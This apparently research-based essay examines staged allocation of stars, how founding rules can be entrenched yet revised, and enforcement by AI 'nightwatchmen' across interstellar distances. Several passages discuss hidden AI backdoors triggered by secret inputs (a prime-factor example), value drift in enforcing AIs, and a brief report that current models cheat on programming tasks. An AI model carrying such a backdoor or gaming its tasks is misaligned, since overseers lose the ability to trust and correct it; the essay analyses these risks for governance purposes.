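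The rule for later rounds determines how much the schedule keeps open in practice. Suppose one of ten factions gets 60% of the first tenth, which is 6% of everything. If all ten factions share the remaining 90% equally, this faction receives another 9% and ends with 15%. If later rounds are auctions and factions pay with what they already own in space, it can buy about 60% of each round and end with 60% of everything, the same as without stages. If it uses its early lead to take control of the institution that divides the rest, it can end with 96%.

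Dividing later rounds equally by population would not stop a faction from manufacturing people to increase its share. A faction with 1% of the population that doubled its numbers every ten years, while everyone else's stayed the same, would have 91% after a century, when the second release takes place. When a commenter raised the danger of people cloning themselves, the critic suggested that the rules could treat all the clones of one person as a single entity. That works for exact copies, but a copy that has lived its own life for fifty years is hard to count as the same person. A faction could also make its new members different enough to count separately while designing them to vote alike.

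An early holder could also buy other people's shares of later rounds in advance. If people can sell what they expect to receive in a century, most of the second round might be sold long before it takes place. Staging therefore needs a ban on selling future claims, even if people can sell resources they already have. People of the next millennium are less exposed to early buying, because nobody can buy claims from them before they exist.

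The critic would release resources in stages, by distance. The first round would cover everything within 1,000 light-years, and each later round would use some future competition or civic process to assign the next shell, also 1,000 light-years thick. The first round would settle who owns millions of stars, but these are less than a trillionth of the stars within reach. The second round would cover seven times the volume of the first, and the tenth would cover 271 times the volume of the first.

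This leaves a far larger share of resources for later decisions than the supplement's schedule does. But the first region includes the solar system and every nearby launch site, so its owners would start closest to each new shell and have the most industry for reaching it. They might occupy the next shell before anyone had decided who should have it. Dividing this small first region equally could therefore matter more than the rule for dividing any later one.

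The critic accepts that later rounds would need adjustments if people can use their existing resources to enhance themselves. In the critic's view, the great advantage of several rounds is that people can fix problems before the next one, which a single permanent award does not allow. Early winners could use the same opportunity to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so they should have no more say than anyone else over how the next round works.

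### Whether property would survive

Simon Lermen thinks all these plans for ownership are probably beside the point. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the expectation, which Lermen attributes to Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner and perhaps Scott Alexander, that people will soon be able to trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Lermen asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could either keep the universe or give it to a less intelligent species that might later replace it, and expects the superintelligence to keep it.

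*Dos Capital* identifies a similar gap in an argument by Patel and the economist Philip Trammell. They reason that once robots can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the robots' owners, and inequality will grow without limit. This assumes, without saying so, that everyone will respect private property forever, however large the holdings become. The remedies they discuss also require a government that can collect taxes on capital. A government that strong could redistribute galaxies as well as protect them, so the present distribution of property might change even if private property survives.

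A defender of the property scenario, replying to Lermen, agrees that nobody gets anything if superintelligence turns against its makers. But the defender sees a strong possibility that AI will keep following rules like those AI companies publish today, which require it to serve users and obey the law. Existing institutions could then develop into later ones, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to redesign society.

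Other commenters find this too optimistic. Some point out that current models cheat on programming tasks despite such rules, and Lermen adds that companies wrote the rules for chatbots, not for systems able to take over the world. One commenter notes that even obedient AI might not protect today's owners, since technological change has often helped a new elite displace an old one, as industrialists displaced the landed aristocracy. The defender replies that an executive who wanted to seize power through AI would need safety staff to cooperate and would have to hide the plan from colleagues and the government, which would be very hard.

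Lermen's objection is strongest against people who expect their present investments to carry over into space. A claim under a founding agreement would be somewhat different, because the AIs able to enforce it would have helped negotiate it. If those AIs were trustworthy, they could enforce equal shares as easily as a division based on who owned stock in 2026. The reason for the $250 minimum in the price estimate also applies here. If owners had acquired the stars for almost nothing, later governments would have a strong motive to cancel their titles, so even the rich might be safer with a division most people could accept.

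## How rules can bind and still be revised

Releasing the stars in stages works only if the rules for later rounds are still in force when those rounds come. But founders will get some rules wrong, and their successors will need a way to correct them. Any procedure for removing bad rules might also let people remove good ones.

If a rule had a 0.1% chance of being repealed each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, far longer than most laws. Yet its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The yearly chance of repeal would have to be about one in a million for the rule to have a 99% chance of lasting that long.

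A rule that nobody can repeal avoids this problem, but any mistake in it is permanent. If an agreement has 20 such rules, and each has an independent 5% chance of being mistaken, the chance that at least one is mistaken is about 64%. Forethought sees both dangers in its proposal for an AI enforcer. A code that is too broad and too hard to update could block moral progress, while rogue actors could evade a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to update.

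An ideal procedure for revising rules would remove bad rules much more often than good ones. People have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how to design such a procedure and whether founders may bind their successors at all.

### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison (6 September 1789) that no generation has a right to bind the next. He thought the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but cannot control it after they die.

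Jefferson used a French table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire by then, because most of the people who could have agreed to it would be dead.

Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations are free anyway because they can repeal laws they dislike. He replied that repeal is hard in practice because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. An expiry date requires a law's supporters to win a vote to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win one to repeal it.

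In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison liked the principle that constitutions and laws should expire, because it could restrain people from burdening later generations, but he doubted that it would work. A constitution that kept expiring would never gain the respect that comes with age, and each renewal might stir up new factions. If it expired before people had agreed on a replacement, they would have no government. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, and people would fight over what came next.

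Madison thought the dead could have fair claims on the living. People who borrow to repel an invader also protect their descendants, who can reasonably pay part of the cost. And if silence never counted as consent, everyone who came of age would have to approve every existing law, including the rule that majorities decide.

A gap between agreements is especially dangerous for a civilisation whose members could destroy one another. If a ban on triggering vacuum decay lapsed even once, that might be enough for catastrophe. Jefferson's calculation also depends on people dying. If the founders live forever, the majority that made the rules never dies, so the term he calculated for those rules never ends, even if newcomers outnumber the founders a thousand to one.

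Jefferson later proposed a milder version in an 1816 passage reprinted by The Wilson Quarterly, writing that constitutions should provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years. This version can avoid the gap Madison warned about, because the old rules can stay in force until people agree on new ones.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Some political theorists have defended lasting rules as a form of self-control called precommitment. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) models the idea on Homer's Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. A society might likewise bar ordinary majorities from restricting free speech because it expects to panic now and then.

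Stephen Holmes argued in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988) that fixed rules also give people powers. Without settled rules about who votes and when, no one could find out what the majority wants, and each generation would have to argue about procedure before deciding anything else. Holmes compared constitutional rules to grammar, which limits how people speak but also lets them be understood.

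Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) challenges the comparison between constitutional limits and Ulysses tied to the mast. Ulysses knows in advance that his later wish to steer for the rocks will come from enchantment. Citizens who want to change a constitutional right usually have an ordinary disagreement with others about what justice requires, as the founders probably did themselves. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on one religious view after long uncertainty, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key with instructions never to return it. If she later has doubts and asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking sides between two of her sincere opinions. Founders who bind their descendants go further, because they restrict other people's choices.

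Elster came to share much of this doubt. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this was an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. A party that expects to lose power has a reason to entrench its policies, and a faction with a temporary lead in AI would have the same reason.

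Founders who never aged would bind themselves as well as others, so the story of Ulysses would fit them better than it fits the American founders. But Waldron's example would fit them too, since they would have a very long time to change their minds. Precommitment is easiest to justify when it guards against temptations that people recognise beforehand, such as attacking a weak neighbour, and much harder to justify on questions where people are still learning, such as which computer programs can feel pain.

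### What entrenching clauses have done

Under Article V of the US Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. Thirteen of the fifty states can therefore block any change, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. Only 27 amendments have passed. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* recounts that several studies have ranked the US Constitution among the hardest to change.

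Article V also protected the slave trade for twenty years by barring any amendment before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Congress passed a ban in 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed, though slavery itself continued until 1865. The time limit let Americans get rid of a terrible rule, but it also gave traders a deadline. South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade in 1803, and slave ships landed tens of thousands of people there before the ban began.

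Congress later came close to entrenching slavery. In March 1861, hoping to keep the South in the Union, it approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any future amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it.

Under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This rule has no time limit, but it may still be removable. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that every rule in the Constitution can be amended, and a determined majority could try to repeal this one first and then change the Senate.

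Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has a stricter version. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division into federal states. Germans have amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times, and the Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment for violating these principles. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without review by judges, although three of its eight judges thought it breached Article 79(3). The strength of Article 79(3) therefore depends on how judges read its very broad wording. There may also be a way around it, because under Article 146 the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to keep the same principles.

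Some treaties leave the hardest decisions to a later meeting. The 1979 Moon Agreement obliges its members to create a system for governing the use of lunar resources when that use "is about to become feasible". O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, supports the agreement but notes that it contains no process for deciding what the system should be. Article 18 required the UN General Assembly to consider, ten years after the agreement took effect, whether to review it, but the Assembly took no action when that date came in 1994. The United States, Russia and China had never joined, so a review without them could have achieved little.

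The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea called for a conference to review its seabed mining rules 15 years after commercial production would begin. If the conference failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on all of them. The United States objected to this, among other provisions, and stayed out. In 1994, before any commercial mining had begun, governments rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement that also set aside this review procedure. O'Brien credits the new agreement with reviving a treaty thought dead. Governments revised the rules because the treaty's supporters needed rich countries to join, and they did so without using the review clause.

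New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 provided for regular revision by requiring a convention every seven years (Friedman, 2014, *The Endurance of State Constitutions*). The convention of 1791 made major changes, but voters then rejected further conventions for decades. In the 1960s voters let the legislature propose amendments itself, and conventions fell out of use.

The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol bans all mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. It took effect in 1998, and from 2048, 50 years later, any country with voting rights can call a review conference. The ban has no expiry date, although people sometimes describe 2048 as the year it ends. Any change a conference adopts must be ratified by three-quarters of the voting countries, including every country that had voting rights when the protocol was adopted in 1991. Even then, mining cannot start until there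 is a binding system to regulate it. The main weakness is that a country can withdraw if a change the conference adopts has not taken effect within three years. The ban has held so far, but nobody knows whether it would survive if Antarctic mining became very profitable. The older Antarctic Treaty has allowed members to call a similar conference since 1991, and none has done so.

Expiry dates come closer to what Jefferson wanted. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although polls showed that most Americans supported renewal. But a temporary rule can become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. After that, states without nuclear weapons could no longer refuse to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers failed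 to disarm.

In these cases, what happens if nobody can agree matters more than the date of a review. The mining ban stays in force unless countries act to change it, while the rifle ban expired because Congress did not renew it. A ban on weapons that could destroy a galaxy should continue by default, but emergency powers and any early privilege in claiming stars should end unless they are renewed.

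### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on how founding documents survive comes from national constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced those of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 constitutions. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The study counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not.

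The researchers then used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how wars, coups and features of the text affect a constitution's risk of ending in any year. The model can include constitutions that are still in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19% reached age 50. The Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a short description of the three researchers' later book, gives a median lifespan of nineteen years, which happens to be Jefferson's figure. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached age 100.

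Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend. To measure ease, they estimated how much each procedural hurdle lowers the chance of an amendment in a given year, then used the predicted chance. They didn't simply count amendments, because an unstable country might amend and replace its constitutions often for the same reasons. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws against them. Approval by the public or by an elected convention helped in democracies, but not in dictatorships.

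A ruler who cannot change a constitution legally may replace it. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina secured amendments that let them run again, and both constitutions survived. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through their legislatures, so they replaced the constitutions. America's Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. The states never amended them, and the delegates who met to revise them in 1787 ignored the procedure and wrote a new constitution. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, but the country had a new constitution by 1831.

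The US Constitution is one exception. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking. The Constitution's survival does not mean its design is a good one to copy.

A constitution can also survive by losing the limits it was supposed to impose, as when a president removes a limit on his own terms in office. Whether that is good depends on which rule is removed. Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from the country. A majority in parliament voted to repeal the ban in 1842 but fell short of the required two-thirds, and repeal passed only in 1851. The constitution is still in force and is much better without the ban.

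Ginsburg and Melton themselves later questioned how much amendment rules matter. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicts change better than the rule does. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, object that one number cannot capture a culture. Greece, for example, requires an election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment, supposedly to give voters a say. In practice, voters choose between parties for other reasons, and distrust between those parties is the main obstacle to change.

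Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, argues that amendment rules matter. He built an index for 94 democracies of how many institutions must agree to an amendment and by what majorities. He gave important amendments more weight than trivial ones. Countries with strict rules made fewer important changes, while countries with loose rules varied in how many they made, because a rule can permit change without causing it. This seems to be the most careful of these studies, but it measures how often constitutions change rather than how long they last.

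For a founding agreement, the largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't cover enforcement by AI. Rigid constitutions are short-lived because people can overthrow them. If an AI could defeat any rebellion, a rigid agreement would last, and so would its mistakes. Revolution is a violent and unreliable way to correct mistakes, but it has been available to every society so far. Founders who remove that option need to make legal amendment work much better than it usually has.

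### Voting across light-years

Amending laws across interstellar distances would be extremely slow. Suppose a capital proposes an amendment to settlements up to 50 light-years away. The proposal takes 50 years to reach the furthest settlements, their votes take 50 years to return, and the result takes another 50 to reach them, for a total of 150 years even if everyone votes immediately. For a region with a radius of 50,000 light-years, roughly that of the Milky Way, the process would take 150,000 years.

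Distance would also distort the count. If two settlements start with equal populations and grow by 2% a year, one that receives the proposal 50 years after the other will have about 2.7 times as many voters as the other had. The agreement could prevent this by fixing each settlement's weight on an agreed date, but the vote would then leave out most of the people alive when the result arrived.

Once people settle beyond the galaxy, they cannot all vote on an amendment, because many settlements could never get a message home. People in those settlements could amend the rules only among themselves. Different regions would then drift towards different agreements, and two regions could adopt contradictory amendments before either heard from the other. To limit this, founders would have to state in advance which rules a region may change without asking anyone else.

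If physicists found an easier way to trigger vacuum decay, the danger would spread along with the knowledge, so a ban could not wait for a vote. A founding agreement could make the ban binding as soon as a warning arrived, and let it lapse unless a later vote confirmed it. Factions might send false warnings to cripple their rivals' industries, so the ban should apply only if the settlement that receives the warning can check the physics for itself.

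Forethought suggests that the AI enforcers could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. By then, vacuum decay in one galaxy could no longer destroy the others, and the vast majority of lives might still be to come. But the bans on cruelty would also no longer be enforced, although victims would need that protection as much as ever.

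### An interpreter that remembers what the founders meant

Old constitutions also change without amendment, when judges read the same words differently. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 guarantees Americans "the equal protection of the laws". The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under those words in 1896, but ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools violated them. The Congress that proposed the amendment had funded segregated schools in Washington, so judges who considered only what its members expected the amendment to do might well have decided the 1954 case differently.

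This kind of change depends partly on forgetting. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that writing preserves too little for anyone to know what the Bible's writers would have thought about modern technology. An AI, however, could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and then answer questions on their behalf indefinitely. If experience might have changed the AI's judgement, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original instead.

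Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. Such an AI would block attempts to narrow a ban on torture, but it might also block the kind of reinterpretation that ended legal segregation in schools.

Elkins and colleagues regard amendment and reinterpretation as partial substitutes, so when one is difficult, pressure for change tends to shift to the other. Founders who want an AI to preserve their exact meaning should therefore make formal amendment easier than they otherwise would. They could also tell the AI whether to preserve their principles or the specific results they expected. Applying their principle of equality to new facts could lead the AI to conclusions that would shock them, whereas applying their expectations could not. But an AI allowed to follow a principle wherever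 it leads has much more power, and the founders would have to trust its moral judgement as well as its memory of what they meant.

### Three designs compared

Founders could use a fixed core, revisable definitions, scheduled renegotiation or a combination of them. A fixed core is a set of rules that nobody can change. With revisable definitions, the rule and its clearest cases are permanent, but people can reconsider what else it covers. With scheduled renegotiation, people can keep, change or repeal the rule at regular conferences, and it stays in force if they do nothing.

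A simple model shows how these designs trade one kind of error against the other. Suppose a rule has a 10% chance of being mistaken and is otherwise sound. Each conference has a 1% chance of repealing it if it is sound and a 20% chance if it is mistaken. For revisable definitions, suppose four-fifths of the possible mistakes concern what the rule covers, and people revise definitions with the same 1% and 20% chances. The table assumes that people never restore a dropped rule.

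| Design | Chance that a mistake is still in force after 10,000 years | Chance of losing a sound rule within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 10% | 0% |
| Definitions reviewed every 1,000 years | 3% | 9%, but only outside the clearest cases |
| Renegotiation every 1,000 years | 1% | 9% |
| Renegotiation every 100 years | Almost 0% | 57% |

Frequent conferences correct mistakes sooner. On average, a mistake lasts about 500 years if conferences meet every century and 5,000 years if they meet every millennium. But frequent conferences also have more chances to repeal good rules. These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on conferences being much better than chance at recognising mistakes. If they were equally likely to repeal sound and mistaken rules, meeting more often would not improve the mix of rules that survived. A faction that controlled the conferences could make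 them worse than chance.

Rules also differ in how much harm results from losing them when they are needed or keeping them when they are not. A ban on triggering vacuum decay belongs in a fixed core because losing it once could be fatal, while keeping it unnecessarily would do little harm. But the list of machines it covers should be open to revision as physics improves. Revisable definitions suit the bans on torture and slavery, whose typical cases are clear. Scheduled renegotiation suits resources released in stages, since each release provides a natural date for a conference.

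It is harder to decide how easily people should be able to change the amendment procedure itself. A temporary majority can use an easily changed procedure to make its own policies permanent, but a badly designed procedure that nobody can change will obstruct every other correction. Norway's constitution partly addresses this problem by requiring an election between the proposal of an amendment and the final vote. A founding agreement could require two votes a century apart for any change to the procedure. If a faction had a 10% chance of controlling each vote, and the two were independent, its chance of controlling both would be 1%. But if the same immortal voters took part each time, the delay would give them time to reconsider without bringing in anyone new.

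## Enforcing the rules across great distances

Amending a rule changes nothing unless settlements obey the amended rule. On Earth, police and courts mostly act after a crime, and fear of punishment deters some people from committing one. This would hardly work between stars, because neither the news of a crime nor the response to it can travel faster than light.

### Why punishment would come too late

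Suppose a settlement 1,000 light-years from the capital conquers its neighbour. The capital hears about it 1,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 2,000 years to arrive, so the conquerors have 3,000 years to prepare. If they live in the Andromeda galaxy, the news alone takes about 2.5 million years to reach the capital. Forethought adds that nobody may want to respond, since a punitive expedition would use a lot of resources and neighbouring galaxies might prefer to strengthen their own defences.

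Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. In three months, light travels a quarter of a light-year, which is far enough to reach every planet in the solar system (a signal to Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes, according to The Space Review) but only about a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest star.

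The three-month limit is only a rough pattern. Spain held the Philippines for more than three centuries by leaving most decisions to local officials, although a letter from Manila to Madrid and its answer could take two years. Britain lost thirteen American colonies that a ship could reach in about two months. The limit might also be much shorter for digital minds. If they thought 1,000 times as fast as people do, a delay of about two hours would feel like three months, and a government on Earth might lose control of anything as far away as Uranus.

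Existing space law relies on supervision that would not work at these distances either, so the means of enforcing the rules would have to travel with the settlers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to provide "continuing supervision" of their companies in space, and lets states visit one another's installations after reasonable notice. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that no state has yet tested the right to visit, that governments may struggle to supervise even a settlement on Mars, and that sending an inspector to another star may be infeasible.

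### An AI that upholds a constitution

MacAskill's essay for Forethought summarizes the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* in four steps. The argument starts with a single dominant government that wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police AI might obey the constitution, ask the AGI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from building forces with other loyalties.
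3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

The third step protects the AGI from accidents. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given period. If the government keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. After each period, the government can repair the damaged copies. But this works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it at once, so the copies have to be far apart.

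The fourth step addresses a harder problem, which is that an AI can store its instructions perfectly and still change its values. It has to learn in order to do its job, and learning might affect those values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting each AI to a tested state as often as possible. Copies that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. For the most important decisions, many fresh copies could review the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions.

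If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid whatever argument had divided them. In the extreme case, it would halt progress in philosophy. That would keep the constitution stable but defeat the purpose of a founding agreement meant to leave room for moral learning.

Settlements at different stars could not refer every difficult case to a central judge. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, each expedition could instead carry the same values and a fixed procedure for settling any differences two branches found when they met again.

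### A treaty between rivals

The same method could enforce a treaty, but each side would also need proof that the other's AIs were loyal to the treaty. In MacAskill's version, two countries must verify that all military and police AIs and robots on both sides will uphold it, because one secret army would be enough to defeat it. An earlier treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

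In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the AI researcher Eric Neyman proposes a treaty of this kind for Earth. The United States, China and other powers would first agree on a written description of the duties of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), such as preventing invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. They would then build the ASI openly enough for everyone to see that it had been trained on the agreed text and had no hidden backdoor that would let one party take control.

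Testing alone could not rule out a backdoor. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an AI might misbehave only in response to an input that testers cannot produce. For example, a dishonest builder could multiply two very large prime numbers and train the AI to obey anyone who presents the two factors. Inspectors who knew the product would still have no practical way to find the factors. They would need to understand the AI's internal workings well enough to find the hidden instruction. Finnveden and colleagues think this is more likely than not to become possible if an institution chooses its AIs partly for being easy to understand and spends heavily on analysing them.

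Neyman suggests that if the powers could not trust a shared system, each could build its own. An American AI might oversee most of the world, while a Chinese one oversaw the United States and its allies. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed, for instance over a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

A commenter on Neyman's post doubts that the technology would change much. States could already promise to punish treaty breakers and find fairly impartial human judges, but powerful states have seldom submitted to either. The commenter does think an AI that carries out the agreement impartially could matter a great deal, because it would not use its surveillance for other purposes. This seems right, since in thousands of years of treaties people have never had an enforcer with no interests of its own.

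### A nightwatchman in every settlement

Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system would carry such an enforcer. The nightwatchman would be a superintelligence with enough power to defeat anyone in the settlement the probe founded. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor the growth of local industry. It would also check every new superintelligence to ensure it either shared the nightwatchman's goals or could not interfere with them.

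Every probe leaving the settlement would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the system would spread as far as the settlers did. The nightwatchman would also stop launches that broke any agreed limits on racing for territory. Within the settlement, it would enforce only the short universal code on property, universe-destroying disasters and astronomical suffering, and would otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves.

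The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts if both parties wanted it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his territory with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In exchange, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy will run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one producing hedonium, so Earl may never know whether Andy has kept his promise. Even if Earl found out, Andy would already have enjoyed more than two million years of free hedonium. With a nightwatchman at each end, both could be confident from the start that the other would keep the agreement. Forethought also considers letting the nightwatchmen collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research or defence against aliens, but is less sure about this.

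The nightwatchmen would accept new instructions from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote to add a prohibition. Forethought does not expect the nightwatchmen to need updates about new ways to destroy the universe, because people will probably have learned about most of them before leaving the solar system. If the nightwatchmen switched themselves off once the galaxies had lost contact, and most people lived after that, only a small fraction of all people would ever live under surveillance.

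The nightwatchman system has to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory or build a weapon capable of destroying a galaxy. Suppose such a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a nightwatchman follows a year later at 99.9%. The nightwatchman would take about 110 years to catch up. By then the first probe could have sent settlers to thousands of stars, and some of those settlers might be strong enough to resist. Slow probes, and probes that could not copy themselves, would not need a nightwatchman.

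### How reliable each nightwatchman must be

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", and explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If there are N settlements and each nightwatchman has a chance p of ever failing, the expected number of failures is N × p. To keep that number at 0.01 across a billion settlements, p must be one in 100 billion. Forethought writes of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, which makes at least 10^15 settlements, so p must be one in 10^17.

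Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A nightwatchman on duty for a billion years would work almost nine trillion hours. Keeping its total risk of failure to one in 100 billion would require an hourly failure rate nearly a quadrillion times lower than the aviation standard.

The requirement is looser if few settlements ever try to break the code. If only one in a thousand did, a nightwatchman could miss one attempt in 100 million and the expected number of disasters across a billion settlements would still be only 0.01. But rule-breakers would search for the nightwatchman's weaknesses rather than act at random, and they might have superintelligent help and millions of years to do it.

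The larger difficulty is uncertainty about whether the method works. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted changes in its AIs' values. Someone 99% sure of this would still have a 1% doubt that applied to every nightwatchman at once, and building more copies would not reduce it. The calculation for a billion settlements covers only the failures that remain once the method is known to work.

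### One design or many

If every nightwatchman were identical, they would all have the same flaws. A shared flaw of this kind led the first Ariane 5 rocket to destroy itself about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its main guidance computer and its backup both failed because they ran the same software with the same error.

Forethought suggests building different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose there are a billion settlements, and each design has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 0.1% chance that none has a working nightwatchman. If they use a thousand designs, each in a million settlements, there is a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed.

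Which arrangement is better depends on whether the harm can spread. Vacuum decay could spread from any unguarded settlement to all the others, so a single design is safer, with a 0.1% risk instead of up to 63%. With torture, which does not spread, the expected number of unguarded settlements is a million either way. Variety only makes it very unlikely that every settlement will be unguarded at once.

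The expected number of failures is therefore a poor standard for identical copies. For disasters that spread, the chance of at least one failure is what matters. If a billion copies had a one in a million chance of sharing a flaw that made them all fail, the expected number of failures would be 1,000, but the chance of any failure would be only one in a million.

Variety helps most when the nightwatchmen themselves become the danger. If every settlement used the same design and a flaw turned it against the people it guarded, nobody would be free to resist. With a thousand designs, most settlements would escape the flaw and could warn others.

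A settlement might also have several different nightwatchmen. Neyman suggests something similar for Earth, with one AI deciding what to do, another checking that this is within its authority, and a third carrying it out. Suppose there are three designs, each with a one in a thousand chance of missing a forbidden act and the same chance of intervening wrongly. If their errors are independent, the combined error rates depend on how many must agree before they act.

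| Rule for acting | Chance of missing a forbidden act | Chance of a wrongful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act alone | 1 in a billion | 3 in a thousand |
| Two must agree | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three must agree | 3 in a thousand | 1 in a billion |

The number of nightwatchmen who must agree could vary with the danger. Any one of them might be able to halt work on a suspected vacuum decay device, while all three would have to agree before using force in a property dispute. Adding a fourth design would lower the chance of missing a device to one in a trillion, which would meet Forethought's standard for a billion settlements.

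But independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people find the same things difficult. All the nightwatchman designs would come from one civilisation with one theory of physics. If that theory missed a way to trigger vacuum decay, every design would miss it too.

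### What settlers would give up

To enforce the code, the nightwatchman would look for superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it. This might mean watching every large factory in a star system, but perhaps not individuals. Monitoring could be looser where less is at stake. A few people might evade their galactic taxes, but nobody could build a vacuum decay device undetected. The ban on astronomical suffering would be the most intrusive rule to enforce.

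Cost would barely limit surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to keep falling. A rich civilisation could afford an AI observer for every inhabitant. Settlers' privacy would therefore depend on how the designers restricted the nightwatchman. One approach, "structured transparency", would let the nightwatchman answer a particular question, such as whether anyone is building a certain machine, without revealing anything else.

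Settlers would also lose the ability to overthrow their enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a system can prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting. But voting would help only if the nightwatchmen obeyed the result, and they would need a channel for receiving new instructions. That channel would be a very valuable target, because anyone who captured it or learned to forge its messages could command every settlement within reach. Closing the channel would remove this danger, but it would also make every mistake in the original code permanent.

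Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event, so it supports the proposal only if there are strong guarantees that the code would stay narrow. It does not think people should trust any present government with this power, because tools that find terrorists could also be used to find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits.

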